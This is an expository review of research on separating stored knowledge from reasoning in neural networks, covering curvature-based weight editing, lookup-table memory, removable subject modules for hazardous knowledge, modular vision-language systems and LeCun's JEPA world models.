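Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights. The team, at the AI company Goodfire, relied on a property called loss curvature. The loss measures how badly a network predicts text. Once training has brought the loss close to a minimum, changing the weights by a small amount *t* in some direction raises it by about

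½ × *t*² × (curvature in that direction),

so high curvature means that the network is sensitive to changes in that direction.

Earlier studies had linked memorisation to high curvature, because if a network has memorised a text, a small change to the right weights stops it from reciting the text. Merullo and colleagues instead averaged the curvature over many texts, which links memorisation to low curvature. Across 1,000 texts, a direction in weight space with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1, while a direction with a curvature of 10 for one text and 0 for the other 999 has an average of 0.01. Low average curvature therefore suggests that few texts use those weights.

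The full curvature of such a large network is too big to compute, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. It lets them write each weight matrix *W* as a sum of components:

*W* = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ **u**ᵢ**v**ⱼᵀ.

Here **v**ⱼ is a pattern in the input to a layer, **u**ᵢ is a direction in its output, and *C*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. A component's curvature is roughly the average strength of its input pattern multiplied by the sensitivity of the loss to its output direction. Merullo and colleagues ranked the components by this product, kept the top components that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this in three of the model's 32 layers, which they chose by trying many combinations.

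| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Reciting famous quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| TriviaQA with a relevant document | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Logical deduction about seven objects | 32.8% | 30.4% | 93% |
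| True/false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

In the two TriviaQA rows, the model before the edit did no better with the relevant Wikipedia page than without it, but after the edit it scored 7.2 points higher with the page. The model had lost some of its facts but could still find a fact in a text and use it. Amnesic patients such as K.C., by contrast, kept most of their factual knowledge.

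This is only half of a double dissociation, because the study has no opposite edit that damages logic but spares facts. The edit also did some general damage, since the model became worse at predicting ordinary text. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the model did much worse on deduction about seven objects than on TriviaQA before the edit, yet lost less of its score on deduction. Guessing raises scores on multiple-choice tests, but it can't explain the result on TriviaQA with a document, where the model has to produce the answer.

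The edit also removed knowledge selectively, affecting rare facts more than common ones. The model's accuracy at naming a country's largest city changed by a few points, while its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to its original level.

Merullo and colleagues applied the same method to a network that only recognises images. They had given 10% of its training pictures random labels, which the network could learn only by memorising them. After they edited its first and last layers, the network reproduced 3.5% of the random labels, down from 81.6%, and gave the true label for 66.5% of those pictures, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network can evidently recognise objects without remembering particular pictures, though it still depends on what it has learned about how each kind of object looks.

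### Why arithmetic suffered

The edit hurt arithmetic more than it hurt recall of facts, even though arithmetic seems to belong with reasoning. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model correctly worked out 80 and 160, wrote 20 + 80 + 160, and answered 220. The original model produced the same steps and gave the correct total, 260. Scores on multi-step sums fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, and scores for counting objects fell from 62.4% to 39.6%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, the mathematics score fell by about a third while the computer science score stayed the same.

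A model of this size may memorise sums, as children memorise their times tables, or it may have a procedure for exact calculation that very little of its training text requires. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and their method cannot distinguish between them. K-FAC ranks components by how much the training text as a whole depends on them, so memorised sums and a rarely used procedure would both rank low. It would help to test the original and edited models on sums too long to have appeared in training. If only the original could do them, memorised answers would not be the whole explanation.

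The division this study found is therefore between widely used and rarely used weights. It only partly matches the division between reasoning and knowledge, because some reasoning is specialised and some facts are common.

### A lookup table inside the network

Engineers can also keep knowledge in an external store from the start, as in retrieval-augmented generation, which adds relevant documents to the prompt. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites REALM (2020) and RETRO (2022) as examples of systems with such a store. Agents can now write to their stores themselves.

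Cheng's team, from Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, put the knowledge store inside the network instead. They argue that a language model uses much of its computation for what should be a simple lookup. An earlier study traced how a model interprets "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales". The word stood for the country in the first two layers, for a royal title by the fourth, and for Diana only in the sixth.

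The new component, Engram, works in four steps at each position in the text:

1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. It applies eight hash functions to the pair and eight to the triple. A hash function turns any input into a row number in a table, always the same number for the same input. Different phrases sometimes share a row in one table, but they are unlikely to share one in all of them.
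3. It fetches the vectors stored in those rows and joins them into one long vector, **e**.
4. It compares **e** with the network's current state, **h**, to decide how much of the stored information to use.

The last step uses a number called a gate:

α = σ( norm(**h**) · norm(*W*ₖ**e**) / √*d* ).

Here *W*ₖ is a matrix of learned weights, *d* is the length of **h**, and "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the stored information by α and, after light processing, adds it to **h**. If the stored vector doesn't fit the context, α is close to zero and the lookup has little effect. In the trained model, α was high at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way", so Engram stores familiar phrases as well as facts.

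The text alone determines which rows of the table the model looks up, so a computer can fetch them before the network uses them. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion weights in ordinary computer memory rather than on the graphics processor, which slowed the model by less than 3%.

### How much of the network should be memory

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains dozens of small networks, called experts, and only a few process any one token. Most of the weights are idle at any moment, so developers can add more weights without adding computation. Cheng and colleagues asked how to divide these idle weights between experts and lookup tables. They trained models that differed only in this division, with the same total number of weights and the same computation per token.

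The best models used 20% to 25% of the idle weights for lookup. In models of about 10 billion weights, this reduced the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Using much more for lookup made the models worse again, because a table of phrases can't do computation that depends on the context.

The team then trained two larger models with 26.7 billion weights each, of which 3.8 billion were active for any given token. One model selected from 72 experts per layer, while the other selected from 55 and had 5.7 billion of its weights in lookup tables.

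| Test | Experts only | Experts and lookup |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| MMLU (examination questions) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3% | 30.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8% | 40.8% |

The model with lookup did better on every benchmark in the comparison, but its gains on the two tests of factual recall were among the smallest. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the early layers no longer having to recognise familiar phrases, which leaves more of the network for reasoning. They found that the fifth layer of the model with lookup most resembled about the twelfth layer of the model without it. Lookup also helped with finding several hidden items in a long text. On that test, a version of the lookup model with the same loss as the model without lookup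 scored 97.0%, against 84.2%.

The explanation is plausible, but similarity between layers doesn't show that the freed layers did the extra reasoning. A more direct test would check whether the gains on reasoning problems disappear when the problems contain no familiar phrases for the table to supply.

Cheng and colleagues also switched off the lookup in the trained model. Scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their usual level, while scores on reading comprehension stayed between 81% and 93%. This is good evidence that the trained model kept much of its factual knowledge in the tables, or at least could not retrieve it without them. It doesn't show that the facts had to be stored there. With the lookup off, the model answered about 15% of TriviaQA questions correctly, 29% of its usual score, but the model trained without tables answered 48.8%. The experts can evidently store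 the same facts when a model has no tables.

The experiment also does not show that reasoning would survive without the lookup. The researchers concentrated on facts and reading because the rest of the network had learned to depend on the lookup, and they thought removing it would produce unreliable results on tasks that mix several abilities.

Other developers have since taken up the idea. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model with 125 billion weights and another 51 billion in lookup tables. It beats a predecessor with 397 billion weights on eight of 14 benchmarks and scores within 2.6 points of it on the rest. The model has several other new features, so its performance can't be credited to the tables alone. The team also found that larger tables kept reducing the loss after benchmark scores had stopped improving, which suggests that slightly better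 text prediction doesn't always make a model more capable.

Engram uses words to look up entries in its tables, which is a problem for images. *Lngram* (2026) describes a version that forms its lookup keys from the network's internal states, and reports average gains in vision-language models and in models that control robots. *FactorEngram* (2026), which lets stored phrases share components, improves on Engram overall, with the largest gains in retrieval from long texts. However, *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (2026) finds that in biology and chemistry problems, lookup corrects some failures of reasoning and causes others. It proposes a router that controls when the model uses its memory.

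### Fetching knowledge by topic

*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes a system that combines a small language model, called the anchor, with a large bank of extra weights, and fetches only the weights that suit each question. The researchers sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by topic, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until they had four levels. Each group has its own block of weights, so training on a document about chemical elements changes the blocks for its topics but not those for football or cookery. When someone asks a question, the system finds the closest group at each level and adds its block to the anchor.

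Fetched memory helped most with rare facts. A model with 1.4 billion weights gave the correct atomic number for 17% of the roughly 24 chemical elements that appear least often in the training documents. With fetched memory, it was correct for 83%. The fetched blocks increased the number of weights in use by only about 10%.

To check whether any extra weights and training would have helped, the researchers also trained a generic block of the same size that the system could use for any question. These are the average scores for the model with 1.4 billion weights.

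| Set-up | Common knowledge | Specific knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.2% | 49.7% |
| With the generic block | 64.4% | 51.3% |
| With fetched blocks | 64.5% | 54.9% |

Choosing the right block added 3.6 points on questions that required specific facts and almost nothing on the others. So in this design, specific facts and general ability are largely in different parts of the model. But the "common knowledge" tests mainly require a model to answer questions about a passage or work out what a pronoun refers to. They involve little multi-step reasoning, so the study is weaker evidence about reasoning than about language.

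The parts can also learn separately to a large extent. With an anchor of 160 million weights frozen, training only the memory raised the score for specific knowledge from 34.1% to 39.2%. Training both together raised it to 40.3%. Training both from scratch on the same total amount of data gave a slightly lower score of 39.6%. The memory apparently learned better when the anchor had already learned some language.

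Pouransari and colleagues also compared fetched memory with ordinary document retrieval. On specific knowledge, the 1.4-billion-weight model scored 46.9% alone, 49.2% with Wikipedia passages and 52.4% with fetched memory. Their retrieval system was basic, and the models weren't trained to follow instructions, so a better system might close the gap. Using both methods together worked best in the one model they tried it on.

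### A small core for reasoning

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who formerly worked at OpenAI and Tesla, proposed taking this separation much further by removing much of the knowledge stored in models and keeping a "cognitive core" of problem-solving strategies. He suggested that in 20 years a model with only a billion weights might hold a productive conversation, recognise when it lacked a fact, and look it up.

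The results on fetched memory make part of this credible, because a model doesn't need to keep every atomic number loaded all the time. Pouransari and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Jelassi and colleagues, who added experts to a model while keeping the amount of computation per token fixed. Memorisation kept improving, but reasoning levelled off. This suggests that extra storage does little for reasoning beyond a certain point, though that point could be well above a billion weights.

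The main objection is that a reasoner needs knowledge to recognise what is relevant. Suppose a patient on a cholesterol drug develops muscle pain soon after starting an antibiotic. A model could look up whether the two drugs interact, but only if it already stores the fact that one drug can affect another. Fodor gave a similar reason for thinking that the systems that form beliefs are not modular. A defender of the small core could answer that it would keep general knowledge, such as the fact that drugs interact, and look up specific pairs of drugs. That is reasonable, but nobody knows how much general knowledge such a model would need.

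The blogger Sean Goedecke raises two further doubts. A model may learn a technique from many examples and lose it if developers remove those examples. Larger models also seem to form more abstract concepts. When asked about dogs, a small model may use only its representation of dogs, while a large one also uses representations of "animal" and "pet". Good reasoning may depend on such concepts, and they may not fit into a small network.

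The experiments on editing and lookup don't settle whether stored knowledge can be separated from reasoning. Merullo and colleagues removed rarely used weights from a 7-billion-weight model and found that it kept much of its ability to reason logically. They suggest that smaller models might be able to specialise in reasoning. But their model had learned to reason with all its knowledge in place, and it kept the most common facts after the removal. It might never have learned to reason as well without those facts. The sheep problem also shows that removing stored material can remove a useful skill.

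A better experiment would train models with the same amount of computation and the same reasoning exercises, but withhold more factual text from some than from others. Researchers would test them first on problems that state every necessary fact, then on problems where the model has a search engine and must decide what to look up. If Karpathy is right, withholding facts should do little harm in either test. If the models trained on less factual text did well on the first test and badly on the second, the objection about relevance would be correct. If they did badly on both, that would support Goedecke's worry that the reasoning techniques depend on the examples.

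### Knowledge that developers can remove

A developer may want a model that can reason about biology homework but can't help anyone make a biological weapon. One solution is to leave dangerous documents out of the training data, but finding them all is hard, and trusted researchers may need a model trained on them. Several teams have therefore tried to confine hazardous knowledge to weights that a developer can delete.

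*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a training method that restricts which weights a given kind of example can adjust. Normally, every example can adjust every weight. The researchers trained a model with 700 million weights so that what it learned from 20 virus-related words, such as "genome" and "influenza", went into a small set of units. After they removed those units and retrained the model on some virology text, its loss on hazardous biology was still 0.182 higher than before, while its loss on general educational text was 0.032 higher.

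In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method and used it on a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. They set aside a small group of weights for biology and let articles labelled as biology change only those weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they set the biology weights to zero during training, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they deleted the biology weights.

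After the deletion, the model's general knowledge was about as good as that of an ordinary model with 5% less training. It lost some knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment, but still knew more about them than a model that had never seen articles on those subjects. It also knew less biology than models that were trained without the biology articles and did equally well on other subjects. This is possible because articles on other subjects contain some biology too, and the biology weights tend to absorb it once they have begun to specialise, even when nobody has labelled it.

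The removal was also hard to undo. Retraining the model until it matched an ordinary one on biology took 92 million tokens of biology text. A model that had learned biology normally and then undergone a standard "unlearning" procedure needed only 13 million. Unlearning after training seems to leave much of the knowledge in place and only make it harder to reach.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model several removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could switch on any combination for a particular user. The researchers measured each version by its compute ratio:

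compute ratio = (training an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss) / (ordinary model's full training).

In a preliminary test on children's stories, where the modules held different topics, the ratio for the remaining topics was 0.94, meaning the model did as well on them as an ordinary model after 94% of its training. It scored 0.61 on a topic whose module the researchers had switched off. Even a model that had never seen the topic scored 0.65, because much of what helps to predict one kind of story also helps with others. Switching off a module can therefore remove only what is specific to its topic.

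In the tests on the four hazardous or specialised subjects, a model with 800 million weights did nearly as well on general text as an ordinary model. The method worked up to 5 billion weights, the largest size the researchers tried. It was especially useful when labels were missing. With half the training data unlabelled, the compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 when the researchers only left out the labelled documents.

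Both teams used small models and measured how well the models predicted text, which is an imperfect guide to whether they could help with a dangerous task. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training to follow instructions would weaken the separation. They warn that clean removal may be impossible where a harmful ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. For example, designing vaccines requires much of the same virology as designing weapons.

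Removing knowledge for safety is also in tension with building a small core that reasons well from documents. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could restore some of the missing ability by putting the dangerous information in the prompt. Deleting stored facts therefore gives less protection when a model is better at using facts in its prompt.

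## Jointly trained networks compared with systems joined from parts

Removable modules divide a network by subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Engineers have been trying for longer to divide systems by ability, so that one part processes an image and another reasons about it. The alternative is to train one network on everything together and let training determine where each job gets done.

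### Early modular systems

Jacob Andreas and colleagues described an early attempt in *Neural Module Networks* (2015). Their system assembled a new network for each question from small, jointly trained networks. *Survey of Visual Question Answering* (2017) lists five kinds of module. One finds things, such as the dogs in a picture. The others shift the focus (upwards, for the word "above"), merge two areas of focus, name a property such as colour, or answer from the area of focus alone. A grammar parser reduced each question to its core to choose the modules, so "What is standing on the field?" became what(stand), which no longer mentions the field. Another network processed the full question to make up for such losses, but *Visual Question Answering* (2016), an earlier survey, points out that the hand-written rules still discarded useful grammar.

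Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, made the division complete. One network turns the picture into a table of objects, another turns the question into a program, and ordinary Python code runs the program on the table. In scenes from the video game Minecraft, one question asked whether any wolves were farther from the camera than the animal facing right. The program took these steps:

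1. Start with the table, which lists every object's category, position and direction.
2. Keep the animals.
3. Keep those that face right.
4. Take the one object that remains.
5. Find everything farther from the camera than that object.
6. Keep the wolves.
7. Answer "yes" if any remain.

The code never takes the picture as input. On CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, cylinders and spheres, this system answered 99.8% of questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people.

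Yi and colleagues also tested the system on scenes with unfamiliar combinations of colour and shape. During training, cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders were red, green, purple or cyan. The new scenes swapped the two sets of colours.

| Training of the vision network | Original colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Original colours only | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| Further training on swapped colours | 64.9% | 98.9% |
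| Further training on both | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Original colours, with shapes learned from greyscale images | 99.6% | 98.4% |

The vision network had learned to guess an object's shape from its colour. Yi and colleagues fixed this by retraining that network alone, without new questions or programs, which is good evidence that perception and reasoning can be trained separately in such a system. Separating them did not prevent the fault, however, and before any retraining, three competing systems that reasoned directly from visual features scored higher on the swapped colours, at 74% to 79%.

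### From coloured blocks to photographs

CLEVR objects come in only three shapes, two materials and eight colours, so a small table can hold everything a question might ask about. No such table exists for a photograph, where someone may ask about a reflection in a window or whether a child looks tired.

Errors also accumulate. If an answer depends on ten independent visual judgements, all ten will be right 99% of the time when each is 99.9% accurate, but only 35% of the time when each is 90% accurate. A program that treats every entry in the table as a fact cannot allow for these errors.

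The system also had trouble with language. When people wrote their own questions about CLEVR scenes, its accuracy was at most 67.8%. The vision network read these scenes almost perfectly, so most of the failures must have come from turning ordinary English into programs.

Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, concluded that recent progress on questions about photographs had come mainly from better perception. They replaced true-or-false logic with logic that works in degrees, so that an object the system was unsure about could still affect the answer. This widens the interface, as does passing on the likelihoods of H and A instead of a single letter. *Calibrating Concepts and Operations* (2021) identifies two further obstacles: some concepts are much rarer than others in real images, and some reasoning steps matter more than others. Correcting for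 both raised a symbolic system's score to 56.1%, compared with 54.0% for Amizadeh and colleagues' system and 58.1% for LXMERT, a jointly trained network.

Large language models then removed the need for a specially trained question parser. Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), in *Visual Programming*, showed GPT-3 a few example questions with matching programs and had it write programs for new questions. To find out whether a small truck is to the left or right of some people in helmets, the program locates the people, crops the image to the area on their left, and uses a vision-language model called ViLT to check whether that area contains a small truck. On questions about photographs, this method scored 2.7 percentage points higher than giving ViLT the whole question.

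Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) extended the idea to general Python code in *ViperGPT* and reported the best results of the time on several tasks. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (2023) attributes ViperGPT's advantage over BLIP-2, one of the models it calls, to the researchers' choice of different modules for different tasks. In the same study, breaking up the question in plain language worked about as well as writing code. BLIP-2 and ViLT can also answer whole questions, so the "perception" parts of these systems were already doing some reasoning.

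### Early and late fusion at equal compute

Unlike an undivided network, a typical vision-language model has a separate image encoder and parts that were trained separately before being joined. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the encoder by training every model in their main comparison from scratch on images and text together.

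They trained 457 models, most with between 0.3 and 4 billion active weights. The early-fusion models received patches of the image through a single layer of weights, while the late-fusion models had a full image encoder. To make the comparison fair, the researchers estimated the computation each one used in training:

early fusion: C = 6*ND*

late fusion: C = 6(*ND* + *N*ᵥ*D*ᵥ)

Here *N* is the number of active weights in the main network and *D* is the number of tokens it processes. *N*ᵥ and *D*ᵥ are the same quantities for the encoder.

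Early-fusion and late-fusion models performed almost equally well. Early fusion had a slight advantage in small models, which faded as the models grew. In both designs the loss was roughly proportional to C⁻⁰·⁰⁴⁹, where C is the amount of computation, so ten times as much computation lowered the loss by about 11%. The best late-fusion models needed more weights for the same amount of computation, which would make them more expensive to run.

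After further training on instructions, early-fusion models with 1.5 billion weights averaged 47.6% on five sets of questions about images, and late-fusion models averaged 46.8%. Early fusion did better on questions about text in images (28.1% against 25.8%) but slightly worse on another set (65.4% against 65.8%). At this scale, a separate encoder evidently isn't necessary, but it doesn't do much harm either. The images were only 224 pixels wide, however, and Shukor and colleagues expect early fusion to have more difficulty with high-resolution images, because these produce many more tokens.

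### The value of a trained encoder

Most developers start with an encoder already trained on many images. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had such an encoder with models that received raw image patches. The comparison used 11 sizes of language model, the largest of which had 44 billion weights, with 2.4 billion active for any one token.

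Models with and without an encoder learned text equally efficiently. On data that combined images and text, those without an encoder needed about 1.6 times as much computation to reach the same loss at the largest budget tested. The gap shrank as the budget grew, and Chen and colleagues predict that it will close at about 6 × 10²¹ operations. They estimate that training Kimi K2.5, a recent large model, took about 10²⁵ operations.

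This prediction extrapolates beyond the models that were trained and assumes the encoder stays the same size while the language model grows. The gap was also closing at different speeds for different material. Science problems and charts were closest to parity, while screenshots, printed text and photo captions were much further away. A separately trained encoder therefore helps most when a question depends on detailed perception and least when a few symbols are enough to answer it.

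Without an encoder, the language model learned to do the encoder's work in its early layers, although nobody had designed them as a separate visual stage. At first its loss on images fell slowly, because image tokens were uninformative and the text tokens attended little to them. Then the loss dropped sharply. In one layer of an 8-billion-weight model, the share of attention on image tokens rose from 0.217 to 0.645. After training, the early layers transformed image tokens heavily, much as an encoder would, but processed text about as they did in the design with an encoder.

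Removing the encoder doesn't necessarily let the question influence perception. In these models, image tokens can draw on the rest of the same image and on anything earlier in the input, but not on anything later. If the image comes before the question, the question cannot change how any layer processes the image tokens, so perception can be as encapsulated from the question as it is in a network with a separate encoder.

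### When to introduce images

Developers also have to decide how long to train a model on text before adding images. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, varied this while keeping the total amounts of text and captioned images fixed. All their models had a pretrained image encoder, even the ones they call early fusion, so the models differed in when images were added, not in the number of parts. The results below are for models with a billion weights. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text, and MME tests whether it can tell true statements about an image from false ones.

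| Text-only steps first | Caption loss | Text loss | HellaSwag | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.966 | 3.026 | 48.6% | 70.6% |
| 24,000 | 0.903 | 3.159 | 45.7% | 70.9% |
| 32,000 | 0.871 | 5.854 | 31.4% | 68.4% |

Introducing images later made the models better at predicting captions and worse at predicting text. In the last row, the model was trained on all its text before any images, so it lost much of its language ability. The gain in caption prediction did not reliably improve scores on questions about images, and it shrank as models grew. The difference in caption loss between the earliest and latest introduction was 0.159 in models with 300 million weights and 0.095 in models with a billion. Liew and colleagues recommend adding images from the start.

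*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and Oxford, makes the same recommendation but reports that adding images late worsens visual abilities. In its main comparison, models that started on images later also trained on fewer of them. A model that started on images after 800 billion tokens of text trained on only 100 billion tokens of image data, compared with 500 billion for a model that had images throughout. This difference could explain much of the decline.

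Another experiment in the study gave every model the same amount of image training after text-only phases of different lengths. The longer the text-only phase, the less the models attended to images when captioning them, which the researchers call "vision laziness". They also trained text, image understanding and image generation in separate stages, in all six possible orders. On visual tasks, no order matched joint training with the same total amount of each kind of training. Joint training therefore has an advantage that the quantity of image data doesn't explain, although strictly separate stages are an extreme form of separate training.

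*Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a related effect in small networks learning from examples in the prompt. The kind of input a network learned first dominated, but this dominance reversed when the network learned both kinds together. The reversal also depended on which input came directly before the answer, so training order was not the only cause.

Most vision-language models still have an image encoder, but Chen and colleagues list Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as models without a separate one. Liew and colleagues list Mistral Large 4 and the later Inkling 2 Small among those that use a pretrained encoder. Kimi K2.5's training included images from early on. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), freezing the encoder makes training simpler but prevents the encoder from adapting to what the language model needs.

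### Whether training finds a useful division

A developer could provide several modules and let training determine what each one does, instead of assigning the jobs in advance. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this on artificial problems where they knew the correct assignment. A typical problem gave the network two numbers and a code for the rule that combined them. One rule might add the numbers and another multiply them. The problems had between 2 and 32 rules, and the modular networks had one module for each rule.

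A modular network's answer was a weighted sum of its modules' answers,

ŷ = Σ *p*ₘ ŷₘ,

where ŷₘ is the answer from module *m* and *p*ₘ is how much the network relies on it. The researchers trained about 20,000 models of four kinds. Some were single undivided networks. Some had modules and learned the weights *p*ₘ from all the input, while others could base these weights only on the code for the rule. In the last kind, the researchers themselves assigned one module to each rule.

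The networks with assigned modules usually did best, especially when there were many rules. Networks that had to learn the assignment did only slightly better than undivided ones. In some of these networks, one module was never used while another handled two rules, a failure called collapse. In others, several modules shared each rule and none specialised. Specifying which part of the input identified the rule helped, but ordinary training still often failed to find a good division of labour, even though one existed.

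Collapse is the easier failure to prevent. Mittal and colleagues suggested penalising uneven use of the modules, and Shukor and colleagues did this when they trained early-fusion models with eight expert sub-networks in each layer. An even workload doesn't guarantee specialisation, though, because assigning tokens to experts at random would also be even. Shukor and colleagues therefore measured specialisation with

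score = 1 − H(*p*),

where *p* is the share of an expert's tokens that come from text, and H is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether one of its tokens is text or image. An expert that processes equal numbers of each scores 0, one with nine text tokens for every image token scores 0.53, and one with only a single type scores 1. The average was highest in the first layers, fell in the middle of the network and rose again near the end. Models that learned which expert to use also did better than models with a fixed rule that sent text to one expert and images to another. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) found that experts specialised by input type in models trained from scratch on text, images and video.

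These results show that training can produce a useful division between images and text, which is different from a division between perception and reasoning. A network can easily distinguish image tokens from text tokens, but nothing in the input marks a step as perception or reasoning, and both can happen at the same token. For example, a model answering the question about the coffee chart may use the height of Vietnam's bar and subtract the average while producing a single number.

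The Meta and Oxford team tested which components text and images should share. In each layer, attention passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token by itself. Sharing everything made the model worse at both text and image generation than models trained on either alone. Sharing attention but giving text and images separate feed-forward networks made it better at both. Separating attention as well removed most of the benefit. The design with shared attention and separate feed-forward networks resembles Simon's near-decomposability. The benefit appeared when the researchers paired ordinary data of one type with very simple data of the other, such as blank backgrounds. With ordinary photographs, training on images made text prediction slightly worse.

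Developers who know what job they want a module to do can still assign it, as with the removable biology weights. But that method relied on labelled articles, and most of what a general model learns has no comparable label.

### Zooming in during reasoning

In 2025 OpenAI's o3 popularised a way for reasoning to direct perception, according to *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026). The model can crop and enlarge parts of an image while working on an answer. In the usual procedure, described in *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026), the model writes reasoning, gives the coordinates of a box, receives an enlarged view of that area, and repeats these steps until it answers. Reinforcement learning rewards it for correct answers and for finishing in few turns. Other systems let the model write Python code to process the image.

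Enlarging part of the original image can recover details that the encoder lost when it processed the whole image at low resolution. The encoder works as before. The rest of the system influences perception by changing the input to an encapsulated module, as Clarke suggested for human vision.

The benefit can be substantial, as it was when Qwen3-VL-4B drew boxes around the evidence on V-Star. But when researchers train a model to zoom, the training may also improve its ordinary perception. The two effects can be separated by testing the model with and without the tool, before and after training:

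gain with the tool = gain without the tool + change in the tool's benefit.

Suppose a model scores 70% without a zoom tool and 72% with it. After training, it scores 80% without the tool and 83% with it. Its score with the tool has risen by 11 points, but 10 of those would have appeared without it.

Real results seem to follow this pattern. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully* cites recent studies showing that most of the gains from this kind of training come from improvements in the model's own ability, not from the enlarged images. *ViRA* (2026) also cites audits in which the returned crops often made little difference. It adds that many papers compare their zooming models with commercial models that had no zoom tool, which makes the tool look more useful than it is. *S1-VL* (2026) reports that training examples often contain unnecessary image operations, so a model may learn to zoom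 in even when it doesn't need to.

Some developers go further and train models to do without the zoom tool. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) describes a method called ZwZ, which uses zoomed-in views during training to teach a model to notice the same details in a single look. Zooming should still help when the first view doesn't contain the detail or when finding the target takes a long search. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* reports that training a model to keep exploring helps on hard searches where ordinary reinforcement learning stops improving results.

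### LeCun's architecture

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed dividing an AI system into six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how actions would change it. A cost module scores the predicted states, an actor searches for actions with low cost, and a short-term memory stores past and predicted states. A configurator adjusts the other five to the current task. Because the configurator can change what perception extracts, the modules are distinct but not encapsulated.

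The best argument for this design is that the same knowledge can serve many goals. A network trained to turn images directly into actions may need more training for every new task. A world model can learn how things move from observation, and a planner can then use that model to pursue a goal that was absent from training.

LeCun also argued that the world model should predict abstract representations instead of pixels. A driver has to predict where the next car will go but can ignore the exact movement of every leaf beside the road. Networks built on this principle are called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. If E is the encoder, *x* the current image and P the predictor, planning begins with *s*₀ = E(*x*) and predicts each later state from the one before it and an action *a*:

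*s*ₜ₊₁ = P(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

The planner tries many sequences of actions and chooses the one whose final state is closest to E(goal), the representation of an image of the desired result. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) explains that training minimises the difference between the predicted representation and the representation of what actually happened. An encoder could make this difference zero by giving every image the same representation, so designers must add a constraint that prevents this.

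The approach has had some success. *VJEPA* (2026) describes a large JEPA that learned from internet video and, after a little training on actions, could plan a robot's movements for tasks it had not practised. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that such planning took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a system that generated pixels. The difference in speed supports LeCun's case for abstract predictions, but it doesn't show that planning works better than a network that chooses actions directly. *Value-guided action planning* calls the performance of earlier JEPA planners "promising yet still limited". *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) offers the first theory of how errors in the world model lead to bad plans.

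Later versions train more of their parts together but keep them distinct, so a world model evidently doesn't need separate training to be a separate part. *LeWorldModel* (2026) trains the encoder and predictor jointly from pixels. *LeWAM* (2026) adds a network that proposes actions and learns through the same encoder as the world model. The planner then uses the world model to improve the proposals. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) reports that this planning raised average performance across tasks, though it is slow and requires someone to specify a goal.

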